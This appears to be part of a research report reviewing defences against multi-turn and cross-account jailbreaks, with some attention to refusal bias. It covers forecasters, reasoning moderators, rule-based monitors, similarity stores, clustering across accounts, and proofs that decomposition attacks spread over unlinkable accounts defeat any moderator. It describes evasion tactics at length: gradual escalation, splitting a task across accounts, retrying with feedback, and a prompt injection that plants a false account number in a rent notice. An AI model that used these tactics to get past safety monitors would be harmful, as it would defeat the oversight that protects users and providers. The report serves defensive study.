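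The forecaster did much worse as a defence. Lin and colleagues ran four automated attack methods on three models from 2024 and ended each conversation at the first warning. The average attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. If the forecaster had stopped 88.3% of the successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attack methods explain only part of the shortfall, because the rate for the two methods represented in training fell only from 62.2% to 36.6%. The lengthened and rewritten conversations in the dataset probably differ from those that the attack methods produce. With THRD as the defence, the rate in this comparison was similar, at 45.7%, although THRD had held success rates to 4% or less in its designers' tests, so these rates mean little unless the reader knows which attacks were used.

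### Two conversations about car theft

In two conversations from the study, the users spend four turns on car theft and the systems that prevent it, and the forecaster's risk score stays at or below 0.11. At turn 5, one user asks whether gaps between these systems leave some cars exposed, and the score rises to 0.85. The other asks for a safety-oriented summary of the difficulties these systems face, and the score is below 0.01.

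The subject is the same in both, so the forecaster's score can't depend on the topic alone. Earlier answers also raise the risk score at turn 5. When Lin and colleagues removed turn 3, which linked particular cars to current theft methods, that score fell from 0.85 to 0.004. When they removed the general introduction in turn 1, it fell only to 0.72.

It is less clear that the forecaster recognised the users' intent. In the supposedly harmless conversation, the chatbot declines questions about the weaknesses that thieves exploit, and the user finally asks for the material as a way to act without being caught. Both users may have wanted the same thing, but one chatbot supplied the information and the other refused. The two conversations therefore test whether the forecaster can distinguish harmful outcomes from the subject better than they test whether it can distinguish harmful intent.

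If a forecaster learns to treat refusals as a sign of safety, its risk score may drop after a refusal, just when an adversary who probes repeatedly is about to try a new wording. The lower score can be correct, because a refusal does make a violation less likely in the next turn. But it can still be a poor guide to which users the moderator should watch.

### The reply that completes the harm

How early a warning comes also depends on where the violation is judged to begin. In the harmful conversation, the forecaster gave its warning at turn 5, two turns before the annotated start of the violation at turn 7. But the reply at turn 6 had already arranged the separate weaknesses into a sequence for getting past the protections. If that reply counts as the violation, the warning came only one turn ahead.

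*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, which targets this point. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate as locating the earliest turn at which the conversation completes a harmful capability. In the car example, that would probably be turn 6. A classifier that predicts where a conversation is going will sometimes stop users who would never have reached a harmful capability. One that detects completed capabilities has less to guess and can let the preparatory questions pass, but it must check each reply before the user sees it, because by the next turn the user would already have the capability.

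The two targets also call for different responses. A forecast of harm two turns ahead is a reason to answer more carefully or ask about the user's purpose, but the moderator should withhold a reply that would complete a harmful capability.

### Moderators that write out their reasoning

Unlike the classifiers above, which return numbers, a reasoning moderator writes an assessment of the conversation before deciding. A human reviewer can check the assessment, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the decision.

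STREAM, by Kuo and colleagues, puts a small reasoning model between the user and the chatbot. The model reads the dialogue so far and, if it finds malicious intent, attaches a warning to the user's message. The chatbot then decides whether and how to answer. For training, people labelled every turn of 2,177 attack dialogues by type of harm and by severity from 0 to 10, and a larger language model wrote reasoning to match the labels. The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the outset, so they could mark an opening question as part of an attack even if nothing in the question revealed the goal. A model trained on such labels may learn to flag harmless opening questions.

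With GPT-4.1 as the chatbot, STREAM cut the average attack success rate from 83.3% to 40.7%. The same small model without this training cut it only to 79.3%. STREAM's effect varied widely by attack. Success fell from 88% to 18% for gradual escalation, but only from 100% to 90% when several cooperating models planned, wrote and checked each attempt.

Kuo and colleagues measured side effects with exam questions. GPT-4.1's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, possibly because some questions triggered warnings. The drop isn't a false-positive rate, and exam questions poorly represent long conversations between legitimate users and chatbots.

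Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train the chatbot itself to write the assessment before each reply. It contains four parts:

- signs of manipulation, from a list of eleven that includes gradual escalation, splitting a task into pieces, and exploiting earlier refusals
- the best case for an innocent purpose and the best case for a harmful one, each with a plausibility score from 1 to 10
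- an overall risk score from 1 to 5
- an action: answer normally at a score of 1 or 2, answer within limits at 3, and refuse at 4 or 5

Comparing two explanations is meant to keep the model from settling on the first one that fits. A nurse's questions about overdoses might score 6 for a harmful purpose but 9 for an innocent one, and the 9 is a reason to answer them.

The training material included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments, and Llama-3.1-8B first learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the correct risk score, identifying the correct signs of manipulation, and writing replies that matched the correct action.

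TRACE lowered the average success rate of seven automated attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best alternative defence lowered it to 31.4%, but fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. With TRACE, the model fully answered 93.3% of these prompts, about the same as the 93.0% it answered before training. Each prompt was tested on its own, so these results don't show whether a legitimate user who has asked several sensitive questions would get more refusals.

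The model became more cautious as attacks went on. It noted signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and almost never in ordinary conversations. It answered 97% of first turns in the attacks normally and refused 76% of seventh turns. Selection may explain some of this increase, because attacks that succeed early never reach turn 7. The model also takes time to write its output, which averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 in attacks.

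### Rules about the order of events

SpecGuard replaces the trained classifier with explicit rules. After each turn, text-matching programs record which of 15 facts hold. Two concern the earlier conversation, six the user's message and seven the reply. Examples are that the user has stated a harmful objective, that the user asks the chatbot to continue, and that the reply gives procedural detail. Ten rules then specify forbidden combinations, four within one turn and six across two successive turns. One of them is

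**F**(harmful objective ∧ **X**(request to continue ∧ substantive help)).

**F** means "at some turn" and **X** means "at the next turn". The rule is broken if the user states a harmful objective at some turn and, one turn later, asks the chatbot to continue and gets substantive help. The output lists the broken rule and the passages that triggered it, so a reviewer can trace an alarm to the text. The trace's accuracy depends on the text matching, which can misclassify a paraphrase.

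Li, Chen and colleagues wrote and checked the rules using policies, earlier research and sample conversations, and fixed them before testing.

| Test set | Harmful conversations caught | Other conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The six rules that span two turns contributed 172 correct alarms and 14 false ones on the English SafeDialBench, and 184 correct alarms and five false ones on SafeMTData. The order of turns therefore adds information here. But SafeDialBench counts a conversation as harmful only if the chatbot gave a harmful reply. The other conversations presumably include attacks that the chatbot resisted, so 2.8% and 10.7% are not estimates for ordinary users.

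A user breaks a SpecGuard rule only when the chatbot gives substantive help, so SpecGuard detects successful probing but ignores failed attempts, even after fifty refusals. This protects legitimate users whom the chatbot wrongly refuses, but it gives the provider no warning of persistent adversaries. In live use, SpecGuard can still act before a reply reaches the user, because it holds each one back until it has checked the rules.

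A change of topic affects the rule above because one harmless turn between the objective and the request to continue breaks the sequence. For longer gaps, SpecGuard relies on a record that an earlier turn established the objective the user now refers to. It ignores objectives that it treats as out of date, so its handling of resets depends on how soon it drops an objective.

### How much of the conversation to read

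In the schematic conversation at the start of this report, the moderator refuses at turn 4 and the user returns to the subject at turn 8. A classifier that reads four turns at a time never reads both together. A five-turn window includes both, but it also includes the three turns between them, which concern something else, so a long window can weaken the signal it is meant to preserve.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for one type of detector. The detector combines the user's text with an agreeing reply, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a text by how closely its gradient matches a typical harmful one. Sheta and colleagues slid a window over the user's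 messages, scored the text at each position and kept the highest score.

A detector with a three-message window distinguished 537 attacks written by people from 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. When 2,000 real conversations from WildChat replaced the generated ones, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the threshold chosen on the generated conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. WildChat contains some attacks, and any left in the sample would make the detector look worse, but they could hardly account for so many flags.

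When attacks were compared with real conversations, the detector worked best with a one-message window, second best with two messages, and worse with the full history than with short windows. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless text in the window pulls the gradient away from the harmful direction. The result favours a stateless moderator, but only for attacks in which at least one message is recognisably harmful. On 149 successful attacks in which an automated adversary escalated gradually, the one-message window had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and longer windows ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was close to chance at every window length, and the full history worked best.

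These results don't show that long windows harm every design. The gradient detector blends all the text in a window into one direction, much like the version of Hu and colleagues' detector that averages messages. A detector that uses attention can give a high weight to a refusal at turn 4 and a low weight to the small talk after it. A provider with such a detector can use a longer window, but it still has to test whether the detector has learned from its training data to ignore small talk.

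*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use software tools, where an adversary can spread a destructive command over several requests. Before each action, its system, ReDiR, compresses the whole history into a small set of numbers and feeds them to the model, so that evidence from earlier requests can change the action. In training, the model is first shown the harmful task stated openly, and the compressor then learns to produce the same safe behaviour when the task is spread over several turns. Attack success rates fell below 8%, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence, and stayed below 7% on eight groups of tools that were not in the training data. Only organisations that run the model themselves can use ReDiR, because it needs access to the model's internals.

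### Adversaries who learn from the moderator

Hu and colleagues, Li, Chen and colleagues, and Sheta and colleagues scored finished conversations. Some of the attackers had adapted to a chatbot's replies, but none had adapted to the detectors, which weren't running during the conversations. The forecaster did face automated attacks, but its first warning ended the conversation, so the test doesn't show what an adversary could learn from a warning and use in the next attempt.

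STREAM and TRACE faced a harder test, in which attack programs talked to the protected chatbot, read its replies and revised their messages. With TRACE in place, two attack methods absent from its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% and 48.3% without protection. But these programs had been built to attack chatbots in general. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows the format of the assessment could try to manipulate it, or could choose an approach that the list of eleven signs leaves out. SpecGuard has the same weakness, since anyone who reads its rules knows what to avoid.

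TRACE also measures retrying directly. Miah and colleagues ran an automated adversary that sends one message per attempt and looks for new strategies by itself. The last column of the table applies the simple retry formula with a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, chosen to match the result after ten attempts.

| Attempts | Success rate, unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | Success rate with TRACE | Retry formula |
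|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

The protected model's results follow the formula closely, with no sign of levelling off. If the pattern continued, a user would achieve about 62% of goals within twenty attempts at each. Each attempt is a one-turn conversation, so TRACE has no earlier turns to analyse and treats the tenth attempt the same as the first.

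## Replayed traffic: recognising repetition across conversations and accounts

To recognise attempts repeated across conversations, a moderator needs a record that spans those conversations, and often accounts too. Researchers usually test such records by replaying traffic. They mix attacks into a long stream of ordinary requests and feed it to the moderator in order, so that each decision depends only on what came earlier.

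### Near-duplicates sent to image classifiers

The idea is older than chatbots. An attacker who can only send pictures to an image classifier and read its answers can still find a picture that fools it, by sending the same one many times with tiny changes and watching how the answers shift. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the usual defence. The service stores recent queries, converts each into a list of numerical features *H*, and compares every new query *x* with the whole store. It treats *x* as part of an attack if

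‖H(x) − H(x′)‖ ≤ τ for any stored query x′,

which means that the features of the two queries lie within a distance τ of each other. The service can then reject the query or ban the account. One defence of this kind, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Another, aimed at people who copy a model by querying it, forced the attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to make one copy.

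A larger τ catches looser copies but also flags unrelated pictures that happen to look alike. Hooda and colleagues prove a limit on what any threshold can achieve. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, here the chance that two unrelated legitimate pictures lie within τ of each other. Let *M* be the average distance between legitimate pictures and δ the random change that the attacker makes. Then

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ c · M / (1 − f)),

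where *c* is at least 1 and depends on how unevenly the features stretch distances. A low false-positive rate keeps the threshold from growing far beyond the typical distance between legitimate queries, and a threshold of that size can't catch larger changes. Detection therefore gets harder when attackers vary their queries more or when legitimate queries resemble one another.

At realistic rates, the formula is not very informative about the trade-off, because raising *f* from 0 to 1% moves the distance limit by only 1%. The trade-off is clearer in the experiments, which used up to a million pictures from each of two collections. Better detection always came with more false positives. Larger changes were harder to detect, but they also gave the attacker less information about how to fool the classifier.

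The chance of an accidental match also depends on the size of the store, because *f* refers to a single pair of queries. In a store of a million queries, a new query has a 0.1% chance of an accidental match if one unrelated pair in a billion matches, and a 63% chance if one in a million does.

Repeated probing is harder to detect in chatbot traffic than in image queries. The image defences assume that legitimate queries are well spread out, but thirty pupils may paste the same homework question into a chatbot on the same evening, and a rule against near-duplicates would flag all but the first. An adversary can also change nearly every word of a request and keep its meaning, which an image attacker can't do as easily.

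### Matching requests by purpose

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language by comparing the purposes of requests. They assume the service has only the text and can't link any two requests to one person. Their test attacks consist of requests that look harmless individually but together serve a disallowed goal.

TwinGate uses a standard language encoder to embed each request's literal meaning and a second, specially trained encoder to embed its goal. Training moves the second encoder's embeddings of requests with the same disallowed goal closer together, however different their wording, and pushes those of harmless requests away from them. It doesn't draw harmless requests towards each other, and when Sun and colleagues tried a version that treated both kinds alike, detection collapsed.

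For each new request, the system searches all earlier traffic for the closest match and applies three rules in order:

1. If the literal meaning is almost the same as that of an earlier request, the new request receives the same decision.
2. Otherwise, if the purpose is close enough to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks the new one.
3. Otherwise, the request goes through.

The first rule reverses the image defence by no longer treating a near-copy as suspicious in itself, so all thirty pupils get an answer if the first one did. TwinGate blocks a request that is worded differently from all earlier ones but has a familiar purpose, which reasonably describes a refused request that has been reworded.

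Under the same rule, if TwinGate wrongly blocks one person's question, it also blocks everyone who later asks it in nearly the same words. Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by planting requests that would cause other people's to be blocked. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%, because the planted requests contained artificial additions that made them too different from genuine ones to match. A common question blocked by mistake has no such additions, so it can still match other people's questions and cause them to be blocked.

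The dataset contains 3.62 million requests, including 603,842 unrelated harmless ones. The rest come from 250,625 harmless goals and 8,681 disallowed goals. The same language models split both kinds of goal into several requests, so that style wouldn't give the attacks away. On goals held back from training, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the disallowed ones. It blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, while a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests blocked over 10% of them.

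A goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any of its requests. In a test with one attack per goal, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the adversary had already received one or two answers. TwinGate's false-positive rate is about four times the rate Anthropic reports for its current classifiers on real traffic. If errors were independent, about 2% of users who sent ten requests would have at least one wrongly blocked.

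TwinGate did better against an automated adversary that read its decisions and tried again. The adversary succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Rewording every request raised this to 16%, and access to the encoder's exact parameters raised it to 18%. None of these rates rose much with further attempts. With TRACE, which starts afresh with each conversation, the success rate climbed about as fast as the retry formula predicts. TwinGate also stores failed attempts, so it can match later attempts against them.

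The experiment makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, the harmless requests came from general instruction collections, and Sun and colleagues removed anything a safety classifier flagged, so few legitimate users in the data wanted the same things as the adversaries. Second, the memory is short. One graphics processor holds about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. Merging similar old entries would extend this to almost seven hours, since it preserved most of the detection with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. A large service can extend the memory further by adding hardware, but adversaries can still outlast it by waiting longer between requests. Sun and colleagues also note that keeping users' requests indefinitely would violate privacy principles even if storage were free.

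### Reading several sessions at once

Keeping less data may even help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of 26 kinds of attack that unfold over several sessions with an AI agent. Each is set in one of seven working roles, such as customer support, with written rules that define what counts as a violation. Some harmless scenarios are designed to resemble attacks, and the benchmark reports false alarms on these separately.

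Azarafrooz compared three monitors built on the same language model. One assessed each session separately, one read the complete log of all sessions, and one read at most 50 fragments that a ranking program had picked as the most informative. On a set of scenarios that included attacks invisible in any single session, the first two monitors' detection rates were about half what they had been on an easier set. Only the monitor with 50 fragments performed well on both sets.

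One would expect the single-session monitor to fail. But the full-log monitor had all the evidence, and the log was well within the model's text limit, so it must have overlooked that evidence. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with Llama 3.3, which barely benefited from reading the whole conversation. A full log carries another risk, because messages that are harmless in separate sessions can combine into an instruction that manipulates the monitor.

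The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each set and uses models from one company and unrefined prompts, and Azarafrooz claims only broad patterns. The benchmark also provides each scenario's sessions as a ready-made log, so it can show what a monitor does with linked sessions, but a provider first has to link them.

### Clustering transcripts across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to link activity across accounts. The adversary in the paper has many accounts and gives the AI agent in each one a harmless-looking part of a cyberattack.

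An ordinary monitor first scores each request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness. The system then embeds the request with its context, compares it with the centres of existing clusters, and either adds it to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious members. If the new request scores high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the top scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads it alongside related requests from other accounts and decides whether to allow it. The method resembles a tracker that keeps a running total for each cluster of similar requests instead of each conversation, so opening a new account does not reset the total.

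Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in recorded agent traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. At modest false-positive rates, the ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one context but only 20% of those spread across accounts. Clustering caught the spread-out attacks after about 30% fewer adversary turns and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

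The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, probably because clusters then fill with innocent requests that have middling scores. Even 100 harmless conversations per attack is far from the conditions on a public service. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the clusters contain about a hundred times as much harmless material per attack.

Testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. The improved monitor also caught ordinary attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, because the adversaries reused variants of the same attempt on several accounts. If someone tries one approach from ten accounts, the monitor can connect the ten similar transcripts without knowing who the person is.

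### An ideal defender who cannot see who shares answers

Similar requests may also come from ten different people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), whose first author, Bowen Sun, led the work on TwinGate, distinguishes requests that a service can link, for example through an account, from requests whose answers end up with the same person. Most earlier work treats the two as the same. An adversary with several unlinkable accounts can combine the answers outside the service, where the service cannot monitor it.

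The analysis assumes an ideal defender who has every advantage except this knowledge. This defender sees all earlier requests to the service, knows exactly which ones the service can link, has unlimited computing power, and knows precisely what each answer would enable a user to do. No real moderator with the same information or less can do better, so the ideal defender's limits also apply to real moderators.

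Suppose three accounts each request one part of a three-part goal. They may belong to one adversary or to three strangers. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat the cases alike. Analysing the chatbot's draft answers or internal states doesn't help, because those are produced from the same requests.

How much protection can the defender still buy? Assume that the adversary gets one attempt at each part, and that *c* legitimate requests for the same part look no different. To block the adversary's request with probability *r*, the defender has to block each of them with probability *r*, which costs *c* · *r* legitimate requests on average. Blocking one part is enough to stop a goal, so the cheapest choice is the part with the fewest legitimate requests. Let *D* be the sum of these smallest numbers over all goals, and *B* the number of legitimate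 requests that the defender may block on average. The lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee for every goal is then

max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the main dataset, *D* is 1,998 and there are 11,393 legitimate requests. Stopping every attack requires blocking 17.54% of the legitimate requests. If the defender may block only 1% of them, or about 114, the adversary succeeds 94% of the time.

### How other people's accounts change the price

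The formula assumes that the adversary's request blends in, which depends on how everyone else uses the service. Suppose the legitimate users who need a certain capability always come through the same few familiar accounts, such as those of established software firms, and the adversary comes through new ones. The defender can then block the first request for a critical part from any unfamiliar account. This stops every attack and blocks only 0.80% of legitimate requests. If every legitimate user also arrives through a new account, that share goes back up to 17.54%, even though the adversary behaves the same way.

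Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. When the rule against newcomers could block 1% of the matching legitimate requests, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% for nine in ten groupings. Nobody outside the providers can say where a real service lies in this range, because public data don't reliably show which accounts belong together.

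Even in the favourable case, the 0.80% figure does not show that everyone wrongly blocked is a newcomer, and that the rule blocks them for being new.

### Retries and feedback

The favourable case no longer holds when attackers can retry. With the cap still at 1%, attack success rises from 0% with one attempt per part to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Legitimate users also retry after a wrongful block, so a rule that can stop sixteen attempts may block the same innocent person sixteen times and use up the allowance much faster.

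This part of the result depends on whether the provider counts blocked requests or legitimate users who never get an answer. If it counts those users, the limit is the same for any number of retries. Neither count is obviously right, because sixteen refusals are worse than one, but a person who gets an answer on the second attempt has lost little.

The adversary's ability to learn is a more serious problem, because changing the accounting does nothing about it. Each decision to allow or block a request shows whether a particular combination of wording and account works. Let *r*ᵢ be the chance that the best combination gets part *i* through. With *R* independent attempts at each of *n* parts, the adversary's chance of obtaining all of them is

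[1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × … × [1 − (1 − rₙ)ᴿ].

The retry formula applies to each part of a goal. If a goal has four parts and each gets through half the time, the adversary succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt per part and 88% with five. The success rate approaches 100% with more attempts unless the defender blocks some necessary part every time, which also denies that part to legitimate users. The defender gains nothing comparable from the same decisions, since a block doesn't reveal whether it stopped an adversary or an ordinary user.

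Sun and colleagues tested whether a practical program could exploit the feedback. They used Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that favours options that have worked while still trying others. The program's only feedback was whether its own requests were allowed. It tried approaches on one set of tasks, selected one, and was then tested on different tasks. Over 3,072 simulated settings, its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an adversary who used one fixed approach throughout. An adversary who knew every pass rate in advance reached 99.8%.

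These figures are for a single attempt at each part of the final goals, so the program improved because of what it had learned on other tasks. A moderator that only counts attempts at the same goal would have missed the earlier practice. The 47.2% is a median over very different settings, so it doesn't measure the strength of any particular defence.

### Ten policies under two caps

The experiments behind these figures use 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that chatbots refuse when asked outright but complete when the requests arrive in parts. The tasks have 365 parts, and automatic tests check whether an answer supplies a working part. Language models wrote the 11,393 matched requests, which ask for the same parts in a legitimate context and had to pass the same tests. Another 1.5 million requests, mostly from WildChat, represent unrelated traffic. Sun and colleagues rotated which of the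 matching requests belonged to the adversary, so that no moderator could succeed by recognising a writing style.

They consider a policy usable only if it blocks at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows five of the ten policies, plus a reference that is given the identity of whoever combines the answers. The adversary has one attempt per part. The last two columns show results on 11 task families that were new to all the defences.

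| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched requests blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
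| Reference: also knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every policy either exceeded a cap or let almost all attacks through. On the new families, with the largest supply of matched requests, the policies that stayed within both caps allowed at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and all of them after two. In a separate check under easier conditions, a simple word-based classifier limited attack success to 8.75% and a program that matched requests to known parts limited it to 0%, but one retry raised both rates to nearly 99%.

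TwinGate and the clustering monitor performed poorly, but the test disadvantaged them for reasons unrelated to linkage. The clustering monitor's judge, a small language model, read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests used for the main test, those characters contained background and ended before the actual question. The original monitor also tracks what agents do, which the adapted version couldn't. TwinGate at first read less than 5% of a typical request. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, its similarity scores were so uniformly high that it could stay within both caps only by blocking nothing. The row with perfect knowledge is better evidence, because reading the requests better couldn't improve its results.

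Whether 22% is too much depends partly on how rare the matched requests are. In one replay they made up 0.061% of legitimate traffic, so the policy with perfect knowledge would have blocked only about 0.016% of all legitimate requests, a smaller share than Anthropic's current classifiers block. Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes any policy look less harmful without helping the people it blocks. They are right that it doesn't help those people, who would include a quarter of the legitimate requesters in the new families. But where the goal is dangerous enough, a provider could reasonably accept blocking them.

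### One forbidden request, asked many times

All of this concerns goals that an adversary can assemble from permissible parts. Sun and colleagues define their tasks that way, and the proof depends on that definition. Repeated probing for a single forbidden answer is a different problem, because the moderator can object to the request itself without knowing what else the person has asked.

The formula for one attempt shows why this is easier to defend against. Protection harms legitimate users who need the same thing, but very few people legitimately need complete instructions for a weapon. As their number falls, so does *D*, and if there are none, the moderator can block the request without harming anyone. The adversary then has to rely on the moderator's mistakes. Learning from feedback still helps the adversary, since the formula for several parts also works for one, with *r* as the chance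 that the best wording gets past the moderator. New accounts help only if the moderator's record is tied to accounts.

A record of all traffic can keep *r* from recovering when the adversary changes accounts. TwinGate's flat success rates over many attempts and the reused variants that Brown and colleagues caught are therefore more relevant to this kind of probing than the 99.4% figure. But both are indirect evidence, because TwinGate's test streams excluded openly disallowed requests and Brown and colleagues' main experiment used tasks spread over accounts.

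Doubtful requests fall between the two problems. A nurse and an adversary may ask about the same overdose in nearly the same words. If a moderator refuses the nurse because her question resembles one it refused to someone else, it is holding a stranger's record against her, and she has no way of knowing that.

### What linkage would cost

The proofs don't rule out a solution if the service gains information that isn't in the requests or limits what users can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several ways to do this, including reliable identity linkage, payment, rate limits and restricted authorization. They acknowledge that these remedies can reduce access and privacy but don't measure by how much, so readers can compare them only by reasoning about whom each would affect.

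Identity linkage addresses the problem most directly. The last row of the table shows its theoretical value if the moderator knows exactly who receives the answers. In practice, a moderator can miss an adversary who borrows a friend's account. It could also mistake several harmless people for one dangerous person if it adds up the requests from an account shared by a family, an office or a hospital ward.

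Checking identities also excludes people without suitable documents, and it may deter those who most need privacy, such as someone asking about an abusive partner or an addiction. Linking conversations gives the provider a history of sensitive questions that can leak, or that a court or government can demand. Every user bears this risk, including the great majority whom no moderator would flag.

Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce that risk by showing that two requests come from the same person without revealing who it is. The scrambled identifiers that Anthropic accepts from its business customers serve a similar purpose within one business. Both methods still produce a linked history, and people often reveal who they are in what they write. A short retention period would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also let a patient adversary start again sooner.

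A service can charge for new accounts without knowing who anyone is. An adversary with a 3% chance per attempt needs 23 attempts for an even chance of success. If the service allowed one attempt per account and charged $5 for each new account, this would cost $115, while an ordinary user would pay once. That might stop a curious teenager but is unlikely to stop a criminal group, and even a $5 fee would exclude some legitimate users. A waiting period or a rate limit on new accounts avoids the fee but slows down every newcomer.

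Authorization can be much narrower. A service could leave general conversation open to anonymous users and ask for credentials only before it provides a few dangerous capabilities. A hospital could vouch for its pharmacists, for example, and a security firm for its testers. Students and independent researchers would find it harder to qualify, and someone would have to decide their cases. But in the replay where matched requests were rarest, more than 99.9% of legitimate requests provided no part of a protected task, so there is little reason to require everyone to identify themselves to protect those tasks.

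## Experiments on how the moderator responds: refusal, silence and explanation

When a tracker, a classifier or a record of other accounts makes a request look suspicious, the moderator has to respond, and an adversary can learn from the response. The response consists of a decision to block or allow the request and a message to the user, such as a bare refusal, an explanation, a question or an offer of something safer. Even a block with no message reveals the decision, and the simulated adversary of Sun and colleagues needed no other feedback.

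A provider can change what a model says when it refuses without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, proposes doing this by steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: no reason, inability, the provider's rules, or ethical objections to the request. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason may influence whether users revise a request, lose trust in the model or rephrase the same request, but they didn't test this.

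### What stricter instructions change

The cheapest way to make a policy refusal-heavy is to instruct the model to put refusal first. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They wanted to know whether such instructions help a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only make it readier to refuse. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

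d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means that it refuses more readily. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the refusal-first prompts. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model.

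At a d′ of 2.35, typical of the values they report, this change in *c* raises the refusal rate from 73% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4.2% to 7.0% for safe ones. On a public service, where safe requests far outnumber unsafe ones, legitimate users would receive nearly all the extra refusals.

Each request stood alone, and the three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The measure also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so it undervalues prompts that tell the model to ask. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports a similar drawback for defences added around a model. The most conservative defences often refused safe prompts, and defences that relied on a fixed rule were the most likely to do so.

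A refusal also has to hold when the user follows up. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested this with 4,000 medical conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The model's first reply was safe in 2,915 conversations, but in 61.4% of those it gave unsafe guidance by the third turn. When the user brought up what other people do, 79.9% of the second replies were unsafe, compared with 21.5% when the user asked about obtaining the medicine.

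*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise found that models became more likely to comply the longer an adversary persisted. This seems to contradict the experiments in which repeating a refused request gained little and conversations settled into refusal. The conversation history may explain the difference. Earlier firm refusals make another refusal more likely, whereas partial concessions remain in the text the model uses to write its next reply, and the adversary can build on them.

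### An attacker who reads every message

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested the moderator's decisions and messages together. The moderator supervises an AI agent that uses software tools, for example to manage a bank account. It checks each action before the agent carries it out. If it rejects the action, it adds a message to the session record, which both the agent and the attacker can read.

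In one example, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The rent has gone up by €100, but an attacker has added a false account number to the notice, so the agent proposes changing both the amount and the recipient. The moderator rejects the proposal, and what happens next depends on its rejection message.

| Message | Effect on the agent | Effect on the attacker |
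|---|---|---|
| Silent: the request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up on the rent change | Learns only that the moderator blocked the action |
| Explanatory: a new recipient must appear in at least two records | Looks for a second record | Forges one |
| FORK: the request covers the amount of the existing payment, not its recipient | Changes only the amount | Learns of no condition that a false claim could meet |

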